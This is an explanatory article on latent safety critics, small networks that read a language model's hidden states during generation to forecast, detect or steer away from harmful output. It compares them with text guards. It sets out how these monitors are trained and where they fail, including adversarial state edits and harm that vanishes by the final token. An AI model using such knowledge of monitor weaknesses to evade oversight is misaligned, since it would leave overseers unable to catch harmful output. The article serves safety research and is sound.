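# Safety critics that read a language model's hidden states during generation

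## What is a safety critic, and what does it do while a model is writing?

A safety critic is a small neural network that scores a language model's answer while the model is still writing it. The score estimates how likely the finished answer is to break a safety rule, or how badly it will break one. The software running the model can then favour a continuation with a better score, steer the model's internal computation towards one, or stop the answer. The language model being steered is called the base model, and its weights stay fixed.

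A text critic takes the words of the unfinished answer as input and computes its own representation of them. A latent critic instead uses numbers that the base model has already computed while predicting the next word.

### One token through the model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces an answer one token at a time. Most large language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers. Each token enters its stack as a list of 4,096 numbers, and each layer adjusts the list and passes it to the next. The list a layer computes for a token position is called a hidden state.

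Inside each layer, an operation called attention brings in information from earlier tokens. To do this, the layer computes two more lists for every token, a key and a value. A token's key determines how much weight later tokens give it, and its value is the content they take from it. The keys and values of old tokens do not change when a new token arrives, so the serving software stores them in a key-value cache. *InferScale* (2026), a paper on serving language models, describes the two resulting phases. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in one parallel pass and fills the cache. In decode, it adds one token per step, using the cache and appending one entry to it.

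After the last layer, a matrix turns the final hidden state into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities, and the software either draws a token at random according to those probabilities (sampling) or always takes the most likely one (greedy decoding). The model then takes the chosen token as its next input, and the cycle repeats until it produces an end-of-sequence token.

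Kong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Representation Editing*, compress the cycle into two expressions:

$$y_t \sim \mathrm{Softmax}(W o_t), \qquad (h_{t+1},\, o_{t+1}) = f(h_t,\, y_t)$$

Here $y_t$ is the new token, $h_t$ is the cache, $W$ is the final matrix and $f$ is the whole stack of layers. The paper calls $o_t$ the logits, but in the experiments $o_t$ is the last layer's hidden state, one step before the logits. The same label appears in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025), which introduced InferenceGuard, a steering method built around a latent critic. That paper uses "logits" in the text but gives the last hidden layer in a footnote about the code.

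The cache is much larger than the hidden state. The formula in *Stream2LLM* (2026) gives 65,536 cached numbers per token for Llama-3.1-8B, or about 4 GB for a text of 32,000 tokens. The newest token's final hidden state has 4,096 numbers, however long the text is. But the cache contains everything from the past that the model's later predictions depend on, as Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) point out in *Plug and Play Language Models*. Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, treat the cache as the exact state of the system but find its growth impractical for safety analysis. They accept losing some information and use one layer's hidden state for the latest token as a fixed-size substitute.

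### Steering without retraining

Developers usually make a language model safer by fine-tuning it, which means training it further to change its weights. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores higher.

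Test-time alignment changes a model's behaviour during generation without changing its weights. The simplest form is an instruction in the prompt. Another is Best-of-N, which samples N complete answers and keeps the one with the highest score. A critic makes it possible to intervene earlier, before the model has written most of the answer.

Ji and colleagues argue for the test-time approach because RLHF is resource-intensive and can overfit, whereas a separate module can adapt quickly when the reward model or the data change. However, the test-time approach adds work to every answer, while most of the work of fine-tuning is done once. Kong and colleagues observe that prompting and guided decoding depend heavily on what the original model can already do. This seems right for any method that only selects among a model's outputs. If the base model almost never produces a safe and useful answer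 to some prompt, there is little to select from. The two approaches can also be combined. Ji and colleagues tested InferenceGuard on both Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, and the safety-trained Beaver-7B.

### Judging text and predicting its end

Suppose a user asks how to open a car without its key, and the answer so far is "The quickest way in is to". The model could continue with "call your breakdown service" or with instructions a thief could use.

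A cost model assigns harm scores to text, and a critic learns from those scores. Some cost models score only complete answers. Others, including the one Ji and colleagues used, score each token, so they detect harm as soon as it appears. But both kinds score only the text they are given, and those six words contain nothing harmful.

A critic has to estimate how harmful the answers that follow the six words are likely to be. Suppose 20 of 100 complete answers (rollouts) sampled from this prefix give directions to a thief, and each of those counts as 1 while the others count as 0. The prefix should then score 0.2. The score should fall to nearly 0 if the next token is "call", but rise sharply if it is "wedge", even though "wedge" on its own is as harmless a word as "call".

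*FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) makes the same distinction for text generation in general. Its classifier takes an unfinished text and predicts whether the finished text will have some attribute, such as formality or a rhyme. Yang and Klein trained it on every opening fragment of each example text, giving each fragment the label of the full text. In one test, the system had to write the second line of a couplet, rhyming with "fear" on the tenth and final syllable. After seven syllables it could have produced "clear" immediately, but it produced "pretty" first so that "clear" fell on the tenth. Since "pretty" does not rhyme with "fear", the system had a reason to choose it only because the classifier was predicting the finished line.

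Reinforcement learning has a standard name for such a forecast, the value function. For harm, with $s_t$ for the state of the unfinished answer after $t$ tokens and $c$ for the cost of the finished one, it is

$$V(s_t) = \begin{cases} \mathbb{E}\,[\,V(s_{t+1})\,] & \text{if the answer is unfinished} \\ c & \text{if the answer has ended} \end{cases}$$

The value of an unfinished answer is the average value of its possible next states, weighted by their probability, and the value of a finished answer is its actual cost. In the car example, if "call" has probability 0.75 and value 0, and "wedge" has probability 0.25 and value 0.8, then the prefix has a value of 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, which agrees with the count of rollouts. Kong and colleagues use the same formula, but with a reward instead of a cost.

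An average depends on how the rest of the answer is generated. The value function of Kong and colleagues assumes that the base model continues without further steering. Averaging also hides differences in severity, since one catastrophic answer in a hundred can produce the same average as many mildly bad ones. Karnik and Bansal instead give each state in the answer a safety margin and define value as the lowest margin from the present token to the end. An answer that turns abusive halfway therefore counts as unsafe even if it ends politely. They also assume greedy decoding, which leaves only one possible continuation, so they don't need an average.

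### Helpfulness under a harm budget

If avoiding harm were the only goal, a model that refused every request would be ideal. Ji and colleagues therefore state the task as an optimisation with a limit, known in the literature as a constrained Markov decision process:

$$\min\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, C_{\text{task}}\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, C_{\text{safety}}\Big] \le d$$

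The task cost $C_{\text{task}}$ is helpfulness with its sign reversed, so minimising it maximises helpfulness. It is incurred only when the answer ends, whereas the safety cost $C_{\text{safety}}$ can be incurred at any token. The factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later costs less weight, and $d$ is the safety budget, the total harm cost an answer may accumulate before it counts as unsafe. Ji and colleagues assume that safety costs are never negative, so a courteous final paragraph cannot offset earlier harm.

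Ji and colleagues set the budget at 10 in their experiments and counted an answer as safe if its accumulated cost was at most 10. A cost model with a different scale would need a different budget. The formula above limits only the average cost, so many harmless answers could offset a few very harmful ones. Ji and colleagues aim for the stricter condition that an answer stays within budget with probability one.

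### Which delay?

Steering takes time, and "latency" can refer to several different waits. Gaikwad (2026), in *Benchmarking Terminology for Large Language Model Serving*, a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force and still a work in progress, separates them:

- Time to first token runs from the user's request to the arrival of the first output token. It includes the queue and the prefill phase.
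- Time per output token is the average interval after that: total response time minus time to first token, divided by the number of output tokens less one.
- End-to-end latency, or total response time, runs from the request to the last token.

MLPerf is a set of standard speed tests run by the industry consortium MLCommons. For the interactive test of GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, MLCommons (2026) allows 2.0 seconds to the first token and 15 milliseconds for each token after it, at the 99th percentile. An answer of 401 tokens at exactly those limits takes 8 seconds. A critic that added 5 milliseconds to every token would increase that to 10 seconds, but would barely change the time to first token. *Towards Resource-Efficient Serverless LLM Inference with SLINFER* (2025) puts human reading speed at around 250 tokens a minute, or 240 milliseconds a token, so a person reading along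 would still be far behind the model. A program that needs the complete answer would wait 2 seconds longer.

Other designs cause delay at a different point. If the software samples several blocks of 32 tokens and shows only the best, the user sees nothing until it has chosen the first block. The measured delay also depends on whether the measurement includes safety filtering. In Gaikwad's scheme, measurements at the application gateway include it, while measurements of the bare model engine do not. Research on critics mostly reports total time. Ji and colleagues and Karnik and Bansal give average seconds per response, and Kong and colleagues give hours for a test run. A reader cannot tell from these figures alone how long a user would wait for the first word.

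### From robots to language models

In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) trained a safety critic for robots. It estimated the probability that a proposed action in the robot's current state would lead to a later failure, such as a fall or a dropped object, and the system rejected actions whose estimate exceeded a threshold. A separate indicator recorded whether a failure had occurred at the current step, which is roughly what a cost model does for text. They tested the system only in simulation, on navigation, four-legged walking and handling objects with a five-fingered hand. A fall is easy to recognise and does no damage in a simulator, whereas identifying harm in text takes judgement, and a critic for text inherits any errors its cost model makes.

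In separate work on controlling text, Dathathri and colleagues (2019) attached single-layer classifiers to the hidden states of GPT-2. The classifiers had about 1,000 trainable parameters per attribute, compared with 345 million in the language model. At each step, the method used the classifier's gradient (the direction of change that would raise its score) to shift the cached keys and values towards a chosen sentiment or away from toxic language. In FUDGE (2021), Yang and Klein used classifiers that took text as input and predicted whether the finished passage would have the desired attribute. On the couplet test, 44 per cent of FUDGE's completions met all the requirements of metre, rhyme and sentence ending, while none from the 2019 method did. Yang and Klein suspected that metre and rhyme are hard to extract from the last hidden layer. The test was narrow and used a small, old model,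 but the result is an early sign that a critic that reads hidden states can miss what a critic that reads text finds.

RE-Control (Kong et al., 2024) made the forecast from the model's hidden states. Its value function, a network of two or three layers, takes the last hidden state of a 7-billion-parameter model as input, and the method uses the function's gradient to edit that state before the next token. The training score combined helpfulness and harmlessness in a single reward. InferenceGuard (2025) gave harm its own cost and budget, and used the critic to choose among sampled continuations instead of editing the hidden state. *Pref-CTRL* (2026) revised RE-Control's training to use preferences between answers and reported consistently better results.

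In designing their critic, Ji and colleagues considered its size, how easily it can be trained for quick adaptation, and whether it can run in real time without significant latency. They do not specify which latency they mean. From these criteria they conclude that the critic should work on the base model's internal states instead of text. At that point in the paper, they offer this as a design argument and give no measurement to support it.

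## Why read the model's hidden states instead of its text?

There are three arguments for a critic that reads hidden states. First, the base model has already computed a detailed representation of the unfinished answer, while a critic that reads text has to compute its own. Second, that representation determines how the model will continue. Third, the representation consists of continuous numbers, so software can shift it slightly in whatever direction improves the critic's score, which is impossible with a word.

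Ji and colleagues use the first two arguments to justify InferenceGuard, but their 2025 preprint doesn't compare a latent critic with a text critic. The evidence therefore has to come from other work, most of which studies classifiers that detect harm, an easier task than forecasting it.

### Reusing the base model's work

A text critic built on a language model also reads hidden states, but it reads its own rather than those of the model it checks. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a guard that contains a language model of 0.8 billion parameters. The guard takes a short written policy, the user's prompt and the answer as input. A single linear layer converts the final hidden state at each answer token into a probability that the answer is unsafe. Each state depends only on the tokens up to that point, so one pass through the text scores every prefix of the answer. In practice, this guard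 differs from a latent critic in requiring a second language model to run beside the first.

A latent critic uses the representations of the large model that is generating the text, so it doesn't need a second large model to read that text. In *ADTGuard*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) attached a detector with 15.6 million trainable parameters to Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They compared it with text guards that have between 4 and 12 billion parameters each. Latent critics are not always this small, however. InferenceGuard's has about 0.7 billion parameters, nearly as many as all of HaloGuard 2.0.

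Reuse also has a disadvantage, because training shaped the base model's hidden states for predicting the next token rather than recognising harm. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Kelp*, a paper on a detector from Alibaba, that superficial wording or a safe closing remark often dominates the state of the last token. A latent critic has to use the states as they are, while the developer of a text guard can fine-tune every layer for safety. This first argument is therefore mainly about saving computation, and it gives no particular reason to expect better accuracy.

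### Does the hidden state determine what comes next?

Ji and colleagues describe the key-value cache and the last hidden state as sufficient statistics for the model's future behaviour, meaning that no further information about the past would improve predictions of that behaviour. This is true by construction, because the model generates its continuation from these alone.

But the text has the same property if the base model's weights are known. Anyone with the weights, the prompt and the answer so far could recompute every hidden state, unless some method had edited the states during generation. So hidden states cannot contain more information than the text and the weights combined. Their advantage is that the base model has already computed what the text implies for its own next steps.

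Models differ in how often they answer safely. On the same test prompts, Ji and colleagues counted 29.47 per cent of Alpaca-7B's unsteered answers as safe, compared with 75.89 per cent of Beaver-7B's. A critic that has seen only the prompt should therefore give very different forecasts for the same prompt, depending on which model is about to answer. A text critic can learn how one model tends to answer from that model's rollouts, but its forecasts will then be wrong for the other. A latent critic also needs training for each model, but its input already reflects the model that will write the answer.

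The cache is also very large. In a 7-billion-parameter model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, each token adds a key and a value in every layer:

$$2 \times 32 \times 4{,}096 = 262{,}144 \text{ numbers per token}$$

After 128 tokens, the key-value cache holds about 33.6 million numbers, 8,192 times as many as the last hidden state. InferenceGuard's critic takes both as input and reduces them with downscaling and attention layers. Ji and colleagues call these inputs "relatively low-dimensional", which is fair for the hidden state but hard to accept for the cache.

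In their method, BRT-Align, Karnik and Bansal use a single vector from layer 20 in place of the cache and assume that each such vector determines the next one. With greedy decoding, this would be exactly true of the cache, but it is less obvious for a single vector. A last-layer state fixes only the probabilities of the next token, since the model needs the cache to compute the token after that. If two different texts led to the same vector, they could continue differently, and the critic could not tell them apart.

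### Can one vector identify the whole text?

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that such coincidences almost never happen. For two different prompts $s$ and $s'$, they consider the squared distance between the final hidden states of the last token, as a function of the model's weights $\theta$:

$$g(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta) \rVert^2$$

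A transformer's operations are smooth enough that $g$ is a real-analytic function, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so thin that randomly chosen weights have zero probability of landing on it. To rule out the first case, it is enough to find one setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different last-token states. If the prompts first differ at an earlier word, for example, one can set an attention head so that the last token attends almost entirely to that word, which makes the states differ. The proof then shows that gradient descent, in any finite number of steps, does not move the weights onto the thin set. So with probability one, no two prompts within the model's context length share a last-token state.

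The proof assumes exact arithmetic, so the paper also tested real models for collisions. It compared about 5 billion pairs from 100,000 prompts and found none. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two closest states were 0.001 apart after the first layer, 0.129 apart halfway through the model and 0.620 apart at the last layer. For GPT-2 Small and Gemma 3 1B, the paper also took the ten prompts with the closest states and appended every token in the vocabulary to each. This produced more than 343 billion pairs per model and no collisions.

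The theorem supports Karnik and Bansal's assumption in principle. It covers the full stack of layers, but the same proof should work for a stack cut off at layer 20. If the vector identifies the text, it also determines what greedy decoding will produce from that text.

A small critic may still be unable to extract this information. Nikolaou and colleagues have an algorithm that recovers a prompt exactly, but it needs the hidden states at every position. It rebuilds the prompt from left to right, trying candidate tokens at each position until one reproduces the observed state. On a compressed Llama-3.1-8B, recovering ten tokens took an average of 549 seconds. They leave efficient recovery from the last state alone to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also distinguishes between the existence of a single correct answer and the difficulty of computing it.

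Being able to identify the text from hidden states is also a weak reason to prefer them as input, because the prompt itself identifies the text too. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the proof to the model's next-token probabilities, which would then also identify the prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a classifier on hidden states fails, missing information is not the reason. This is of limited help to someone building a critic, because a small network may never learn to use very slight differences. A distance of 0.620 spread evenly over 4,096 numbers, for example, is about 0.01 per number.

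### Between one vector and the whole cache

Some designs keep more than one vector but much less than the cache. Li and colleagues point out that harm may appear in the middle of an answer and be gone by the end, so a single late state is a poor guide to it. Kelp therefore keeps a running memory. At each token it compresses the new hidden state into a shorter vector and updates the memory $s$:

$$s'_t = (1 - z_t) \odot s_{t-1} + z_t \odot \hat{s}_t$$

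Here $\hat{s}_t$ is a proposed new memory, computed from the compressed state and part of the old memory. The gate $z_t$ contains a number between 0 and 1 for each memory entry, and $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. A value near 1 overwrites the old entry, and a value near 0 preserves it. Kelp then moves the result slightly further in the direction of the latest change to anticipate rising risk. The memory starts from a summary of the prompt and stays the same size however long the answer becomes. But Kelp must keep or discard information before the rest of the answer is available. If the memory discards a chemical named in the second sentence, the critic cannot recover it when a later sentence makes it important.

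*Speculative Probing* (2026) offers another compromise. It similarly argues that one or a few last-token states are not enough for tasks with long-range dependencies. Some recent models include a small extra layer that predicts several tokens ahead, which speeds up generation because the main model can check the predictions together. The method leaves this layer unchanged and trains only a few artificial input vectors and a linear classifier, about 16,000 to 20,000 parameters per task. The classifier can then draw on the whole text through the extra layer's own cache instead of the caches of 32 layers. The layer is also a sensible choice for forecasting because it was built to predict future tokens from the base model's hidden states.

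### Which layer?

A critic that reads a single vector often takes it from the last layer, which is closest to the model's next word. That closeness may also be a weakness. Yang and Klein suspected that information about metre and rhyme was hard to extract there, and Li and colleagues have a similar worry about harm. Very early layers have the opposite problem, because attention has barely begun to combine the words. Nikolaou and colleagues found that prompts lie much closer together in the first layer than in the last, which is consistent with this.

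Karnik and Bansal used layer 20 for all five of their base models, to match an earlier method called SAP. But layer 20 is five-eighths of the way up Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers, and five-sixths of the way up gpt-oss-20b, which has 24. The critic may therefore get different kinds of information from different models.

Wei and colleagues let the choice of layers vary from token to token. Their detector, ADTGuard, contains a small attention network called a router, which reads a summary of the prompt and the input vectors of the answer so far. The router scores every layer, keeps the four highest and converts their scores into weights. One module then processes the four hidden states from the lowest layer to the highest, and another combines them with a memory of earlier tokens to produce the risk score. The base model still runs all its layers, so the router affects only what the detector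 reads.

On one test set, Wei and colleagues varied the number of layers the router could choose. They measured F1, which combines the share of flagged answers that were harmful with the share of harmful answers that the detector flagged. On finished answers, ADTGuard scored 91.3 with one layer, 93.5 with two, 93.7 with four and 93.1 with nine. Reading a second layer therefore seems worthwhile, but the differences between two, four and nine layers are small enough to be chance, since the whole analysis used a single random seed.

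There is less support for choosing the layers separately at each token. Adding the router to a simple classifier raised F1 on finished answers from 87.3 to 88.1 and made almost no difference when the detector judged every prefix. Adding the modules that combine layers and tokens then raised F1 on finished answers to 92.8. Wei and colleagues take this to suggest that routing works best together with those modules. That may be right, but they added the parts one after another, so the experiment does not show how the same modules would have performed with four fixed layers.

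### Editing the state

The third argument applies only to methods that change the model's hidden states. A critic's gradient can guide a small change to a hidden state, but text can't be changed by small amounts, since no word lies halfway between "call" and "wedge". A text critic could compute a gradient for its own internal representation, but that gradient would not show how to change the base model's hidden states.

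RE-Control follows the gradient for several small steps. BRT-Align changes the hidden state only when its predicted safety value falls to a threshold. It then searches within a fixed distance of the state for the change that raises the value most. Karnik and Bansal, who developed BRT-Align, report that it makes unsafe answers substantially rarer.

Ji and colleagues had much less success with editing when they reran RE-Control on Alpaca-7B. The share of safe answers rose from 29.47 to 29.5 per cent, or to 29.7 per cent when they added a penalty for harm. They had developed a competing method and used their own settings for the test. In several of their printed examples, the answers with and without editing are identical, so the edits may have been too weak to change which tokens the model chose.

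Stronger edits risk producing hidden states that the critic scores incorrectly. A model with a finite vocabulary and a limited context can receive only finitely many texts, so an edited state will almost certainly not match any state that text can produce. The critic learned only from states that real text produced, so its scores for edited states may be unreliable. Following its gradient can then lead to a state that scores well because of an error in the critic. BRT-Align reduces this risk by limiting how far an edit can move the state, but this also limits how much the edit can achieve.

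InferenceGuard chooses among sampled continuations and does not edit hidden states. A critic that reads text could also make that choice, so the ability to edit states is not a reason for InferenceGuard's critic to read them.

### Latent and text classifiers on the same data

*ShieldHead* (Xuan, Mao and colleagues, 2025) was among the first papers to attach a detector to a model's final hidden states and score each token as the model writes it. Its abstract reports the best results to date on two public test sets, XSTest and SafeRLHF, with about 99 per cent fewer parameters than the text guard LlamaGuard.

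Li and colleagues objected that such studies used old collections of answers that the protected model had not written. They built StreamGuardBench, in which ten open models answered prompts from four safety datasets. Another model, Kimi-K2, labelled most of the 268,000 resulting prompt-answer pairs. Li and colleagues compared Kelp with small text classifiers, larger text guards and earlier latent detectors. When a single flagged token was enough to classify an answer as unsafe, Kelp's average F1 was 15.61 per cent higher than that of the best earlier method.

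The comparison by Wei and colleagues is more informative because they first fine-tuned the four text guards (Llama Guard 4, SentGuard and two versions of Qwen3Guard) on each test set's training data. They trained ADTGuard, which reads the hidden states of Qwen3-8B, separately for each test set. The table shows F1 out of 100, using the best of the four text guards in each case. "Finished" means a verdict at the last token, while "streaming" counts an answer as flagged if any checked prefix triggered an alarm.

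| Test set | Finished: best text guard | Finished: ADTGuard | Streaming: best text guard | Streaming: ADTGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamGuardBench, S-Eval prompts | 93.4 | 93.7 | 92.8 | 93.6 |
| StreamGuardBench, WildGuard prompts | 85.9 | 83.9 | 80.8 | 85.9 |
| AEGIS2.0 | 87.5 | 85.8 | 86.3 | 86.8 |
| BeaverTails | 87.5 | 87.3 | 86.7 | 87.4 |
| WildGuard, public answers | 78.9 | 74.8 | 78.3 | 73.9 |

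A text guard did best on finished answers in four of the five sets, and ADTGuard did best on streaming in four. Most of the gaps are under two points. On these figures, a small detector that reads hidden states can be nearly as accurate as a fine-tuned guard with billions of parameters, but it is not generally more accurate.

The streaming results may be due to ADTGuard's training procedure, which estimates where in a harmful answer the harm begins, rather than to the hidden states. The text guards were not trained this way. When Wei and colleagues trained ADTGuard with every token of a harmful answer labelled harmful instead, its streaming score on the S-Eval prompts fell from 93.6 to 87.7, which would put it about five points behind the best text guard. False alarms rose from 38 to 137.

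Other latent detectors also varied widely on the same base model. On the WildGuard prompts from StreamGuardBench, Kelp scored 60.1 on streaming and SIREN scored 55.9, while the weakest text guard scored 74.3. In the same tests, Kelp's streaming score on AEGIS2.0 was 49.8 with Qwen3-8B and 82.3 with Llama-3.1-8B. A gap that large between two similar models looks more like a problem with training than a limit on what hidden states contain. The detector's design and training seem to have mattered more here than whether it read hidden states or text.

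These experiments are also weak evidence on whether hidden states help a critic foresee harm. ADTGuard did just as well on the S-Eval prompts when it read the states of Gemma-7B, scoring 93.8 on finished answers and 93.5 on streaming. Gemma-7B did not write any of the answers in StreamGuardBench, so its states worked because they represented the text well, not because they revealed what the writing model was about to generate. A proper test would be to train one critic on hidden states and another on text, with equal numbers of parameters and the same rollouts from one base model, and compare their forecasts from early prefixes.

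### The case for text critics

A text critic can work with any model whose output it can read. Many companies use a base model through a provider's interface that returns only text, so they can't use a latent critic unless the provider runs it. A text critic also stays usable when the base model changes, most clearly for detection, because whether a sentence is harmful doesn't depend on which model wrote it. For forecasts, the contrast between Alpaca-7B and Beaver-7B suggests that a text critic would also need adjusting to the model it monitors.

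A text critic can also be more capable than the base model. Qwen2-1.5B, one of the models Karnik and Bansal tested, has only 1.5 billion parameters. It might reproduce a dangerous recipe from its training data while its hidden states look much the same as they would for a harmless one. A larger guard might detect the danger, but a larger guard is not always better. Llama Guard 4, with 12 billion parameters, scored lower on finished answers than the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Gen in all five of Wei and colleagues' test sets.

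People can read a text critic's input, and sometimes the rules it applies. Under the policy in *HaloGuard 2.0*, refusals, caveats and academic framing are safe, and an answer that first refuses and then complies is unsafe. The policy also lists 27 categories of harm. A reviewer who disagrees with a verdict can compare the answer with this policy, reword a sentence and run the guard again. With a latent critic, the reviewer can still read the answer, but the critic's input is a list of numbers and its rule exists only in its weights.

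Hidden states are no more private than text, even though people cannot read them. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that anyone who stores them is in effect storing the user's words and should protect them as carefully as the text. A developer who keeps the states to train a latent critic therefore has the same duties to users as one who keeps the text, and has far more data to store. At two bytes per number, the cache for a 128-token answer from a 7-billion-parameter model takes up about 67 megabytes, compared with less than a kilobyte for the answer itself.

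## How does a critic learn to foresee harm from an unfinished answer?

To train a critic, developers have the base model complete many answers, score how harmful each one is, and train the critic to predict those scores from earlier points in the same answers. InferenceGuard's critic predicts whether an answer will exceed its harm budget. BRT-Align's critic predicts how harmful the worst point in the rest of the answer will be, so the two critics can rate the same text differently.

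InferenceGuard first appeared in a 2025 preprint, which describes the training procedure. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) published the work in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* as *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference Time*.

### Keeping count of harm

The prompts came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety research dataset with 37,400 training samples. For each prompt, Ji and colleagues sampled five new answers from the base model, about 187,000 in total. A reward model scored each complete answer for helpfulness, and a cost model scored its tokens for harm.

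The harm scores then reduce a running balance $z$. It starts at the safety budget, which was 10, and changes at every step:

$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - C_{\text{safety}}}{\gamma}$$

Suppose that $\gamma = 1$ and an answer has three blocks of text with costs of 3, 4 and 5. The balance falls from 10 to 7, 3 and then −2, so the answer exceeds its budget in the third block. Costs are never negative in this scheme, so later text cannot raise the balance. The final balance is therefore negative exactly when the answer exceeded its budget at some point.

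Dividing the remaining budget by $\gamma$ enlarges it, which has the same effect as giving later costs less weight. Ji and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.999$, so a cost at the 128th token counts for 0.88 of the same cost at the first. Unspent budget therefore grows slowly, and an answer with no harm in 128 tokens would finish with a balance of about 11.4. A negative balance still cannot recover, because the division makes it more negative.

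The cost model can give harmless text a score below zero, and Beaver-7B's unsteered answers averaged −2.89. Negative scores would restore budget that earlier harm had used up, so the update works as described only if the implementation counts them as zero.

### One head for safety, one for the task

At each token, InferenceGuard's critic takes in the hidden state, the key-value cache and the current balance. The balance reflects how much harm the answer already contains, so the critic doesn't have to estimate this from the hidden states.

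The network has two outputs, known as heads. The safety head estimates the probability that some budget will remain when the answer ends. The task head estimates the final task cost, which is the helpfulness reward with its sign reversed. With $x_t$ for the three inputs at token $t$, training minimises

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{CE}\big(f^{\text{safe}}_\theta(x_t),\, z_T > 0\big) + \big(f^{\text{task}}_\theta(x_t) - \gamma^T c_{\text{task}}\big)^2\right]$$

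CE stands for cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the head gave to what happened. If the safety head gives a 0.9 probability that the answer will stay within budget, the loss is 0.11 if it does and 2.30 if it exceeds it. The task head uses squared error as its loss.

The sum runs over every token, so all positions in an answer get the same pair of labels. The opening "The quickest way in is to" may therefore count as safe in one rollout and unsafe in another. For a forecast, these conflicting labels are exactly what the critic needs. Suppose that five rollouts start from one prefix and two of them overspend. If the safety head outputs $p$, its average loss is

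$$-0.6 \ln p - 0.4 \ln(1-p)$$

The derivative is zero at $p = 0.6$, so an ideal safety head outputs 0.6, the share of rollouts that stayed within budget.

When InferenceGuard compares possible continuations, it treats a prefix as safe if the safety head's output is above 0.5. This prefix passes, even though two in five of its rollouts overspend. The threshold excludes only prefixes that are at least as likely to end badly as to end well. A developer who could tolerate one overspending rollout in ten would need a threshold of 0.9 and would have to accept many more rejected prefixes.

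For their training data, Ji and colleagues sampled five answers from each prompt, not five from each prefix. Random samples usually diverge within a few words, and after that most prefixes have a single outcome, either 0 or 1. The critic can arrive at a figure such as 0.6 only by giving similar outputs to similar internal states across many answers. It will be wrong where the network treats two states as similar but they lead to different endings.

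The threshold's effect also depends on how often the unsteered base model stays within budget. A safety head that had learned only this rate would output about 0.29 for Alpaca-7B and reject every prefix. For Beaver-7B it would output about 0.76 and accept every prefix, which would make it right on about three-quarters of the answers but still useless.

### Sampled outcomes or temporal-difference learning?

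Ji and colleagues trained their critic on the actual outcomes of sampled answers, which is known as Monte Carlo estimation. The usual alternative is temporal-difference learning, in which the critic's own estimate for the next state serves as the training target for the present one. RE-Control trains its critic this way. As *Pref-CTRL* sets it out, the target is

$$\hat V_t = \begin{cases} r_T & \text{if the answer has ended} \\ V(s_{t+1}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

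where $r_T$ is the reward model's score for the whole answer. The training program moves $V(s_t)$ towards this target and holds the target itself fixed during the update.

With temporal-difference learning, only the last position in a 128-token answer has a target from the reward model. The targets for the other 127 depend on the critic's own estimates, which are arbitrary when training begins, so correct values take many updates to spread back from the end. The advantage is that when two answers pass through a similar state, what the critic learns about the ending of one also improves the targets for the early part of the other. A sampled outcome only provides information about the answer it came from, and it may be atypical.

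Ji and colleagues give two reasons for using sampled outcomes. Safety and quality each get their own training signal, and developers can change the penalty for unsafe answers without retraining the critic. In the underlying theory, an answer that overspends has a fixed penalty $n$ in place of its task cost. A critic trained on one combined value would have to absorb that penalty. For the prefix with two overspending rollouts in five, suppose that each safe answer has a task cost of 2. The combined value is then

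$$0.6 \times 2 + 0.4 \times n$$

which is 41.2 if $n$ is 100 and 401.2 if $n$ is 1,000. Changing the penalty would make every learned value wrong. With two heads, the estimates of 0.6 and 2 remain correct whatever the penalty.

This is a good argument for separate heads but a weaker one for training on sampled outcomes, because a developer could also train two critics by temporal-difference learning, one for overspending and one for task cost, and combine them later with any penalty. Ji and colleagues' preprint does not compare the two training methods. BRT-Align provides some indirect evidence.

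### Predicting the worst moment

Karnik and Bansal borrowed BRT-Align's value function from reachability analysis, a method engineers use for aircraft and robots. It starts from a set of failures and works out which earlier states lead to them. The full set of these states is called the backward reachable tube, the "BRT" in BRT-Align.

A safety score at every token defines failure. To compute it, Karnik and Bansal used a small classifier for offensive language, trained on about 58 million tweets. If the classifier gives the text so far a probability $c$ of being offensive, the score is

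$$\ell = 0.5 - c$$

A score of 0.4 means a 10 per cent probability, while −0.1 means 60 per cent and counts as a failure. The value of a state is the lowest score from that state to the end of the answer under greedy decoding.

Karnik and Bansal trained two versions. RL-BRT-Align learns from a recursion that carries the lowest score backwards:

$$V(z_t) = \begin{cases} (1-\gamma)\,\ell(z_t) + \gamma \min\big(\ell(z_t),\, V(z_{t+1})\big) & t < T \\ \ell(z_T) & t = T \end{cases}$$

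Here $z_t$ is a hidden state, not a budget as in InferenceGuard. Sample-BRT-Align is simpler and uses the final score $\ell(z_T)$ as the label for every position. The two versions can disagree about an answer that turns offensive and then recovers. In this example, $\gamma$ is 1:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety score | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| Target for RL-BRT-Align | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
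| Target for Sample-BRT-Align | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

RL-BRT-Align marks the opening state as unsafe because the score will drop below zero at the third token, while Sample-BRT-Align marks it as safe because the answer ends well. The failure at the third token matters to a user who reads the words as they appear, regardless of what follows.

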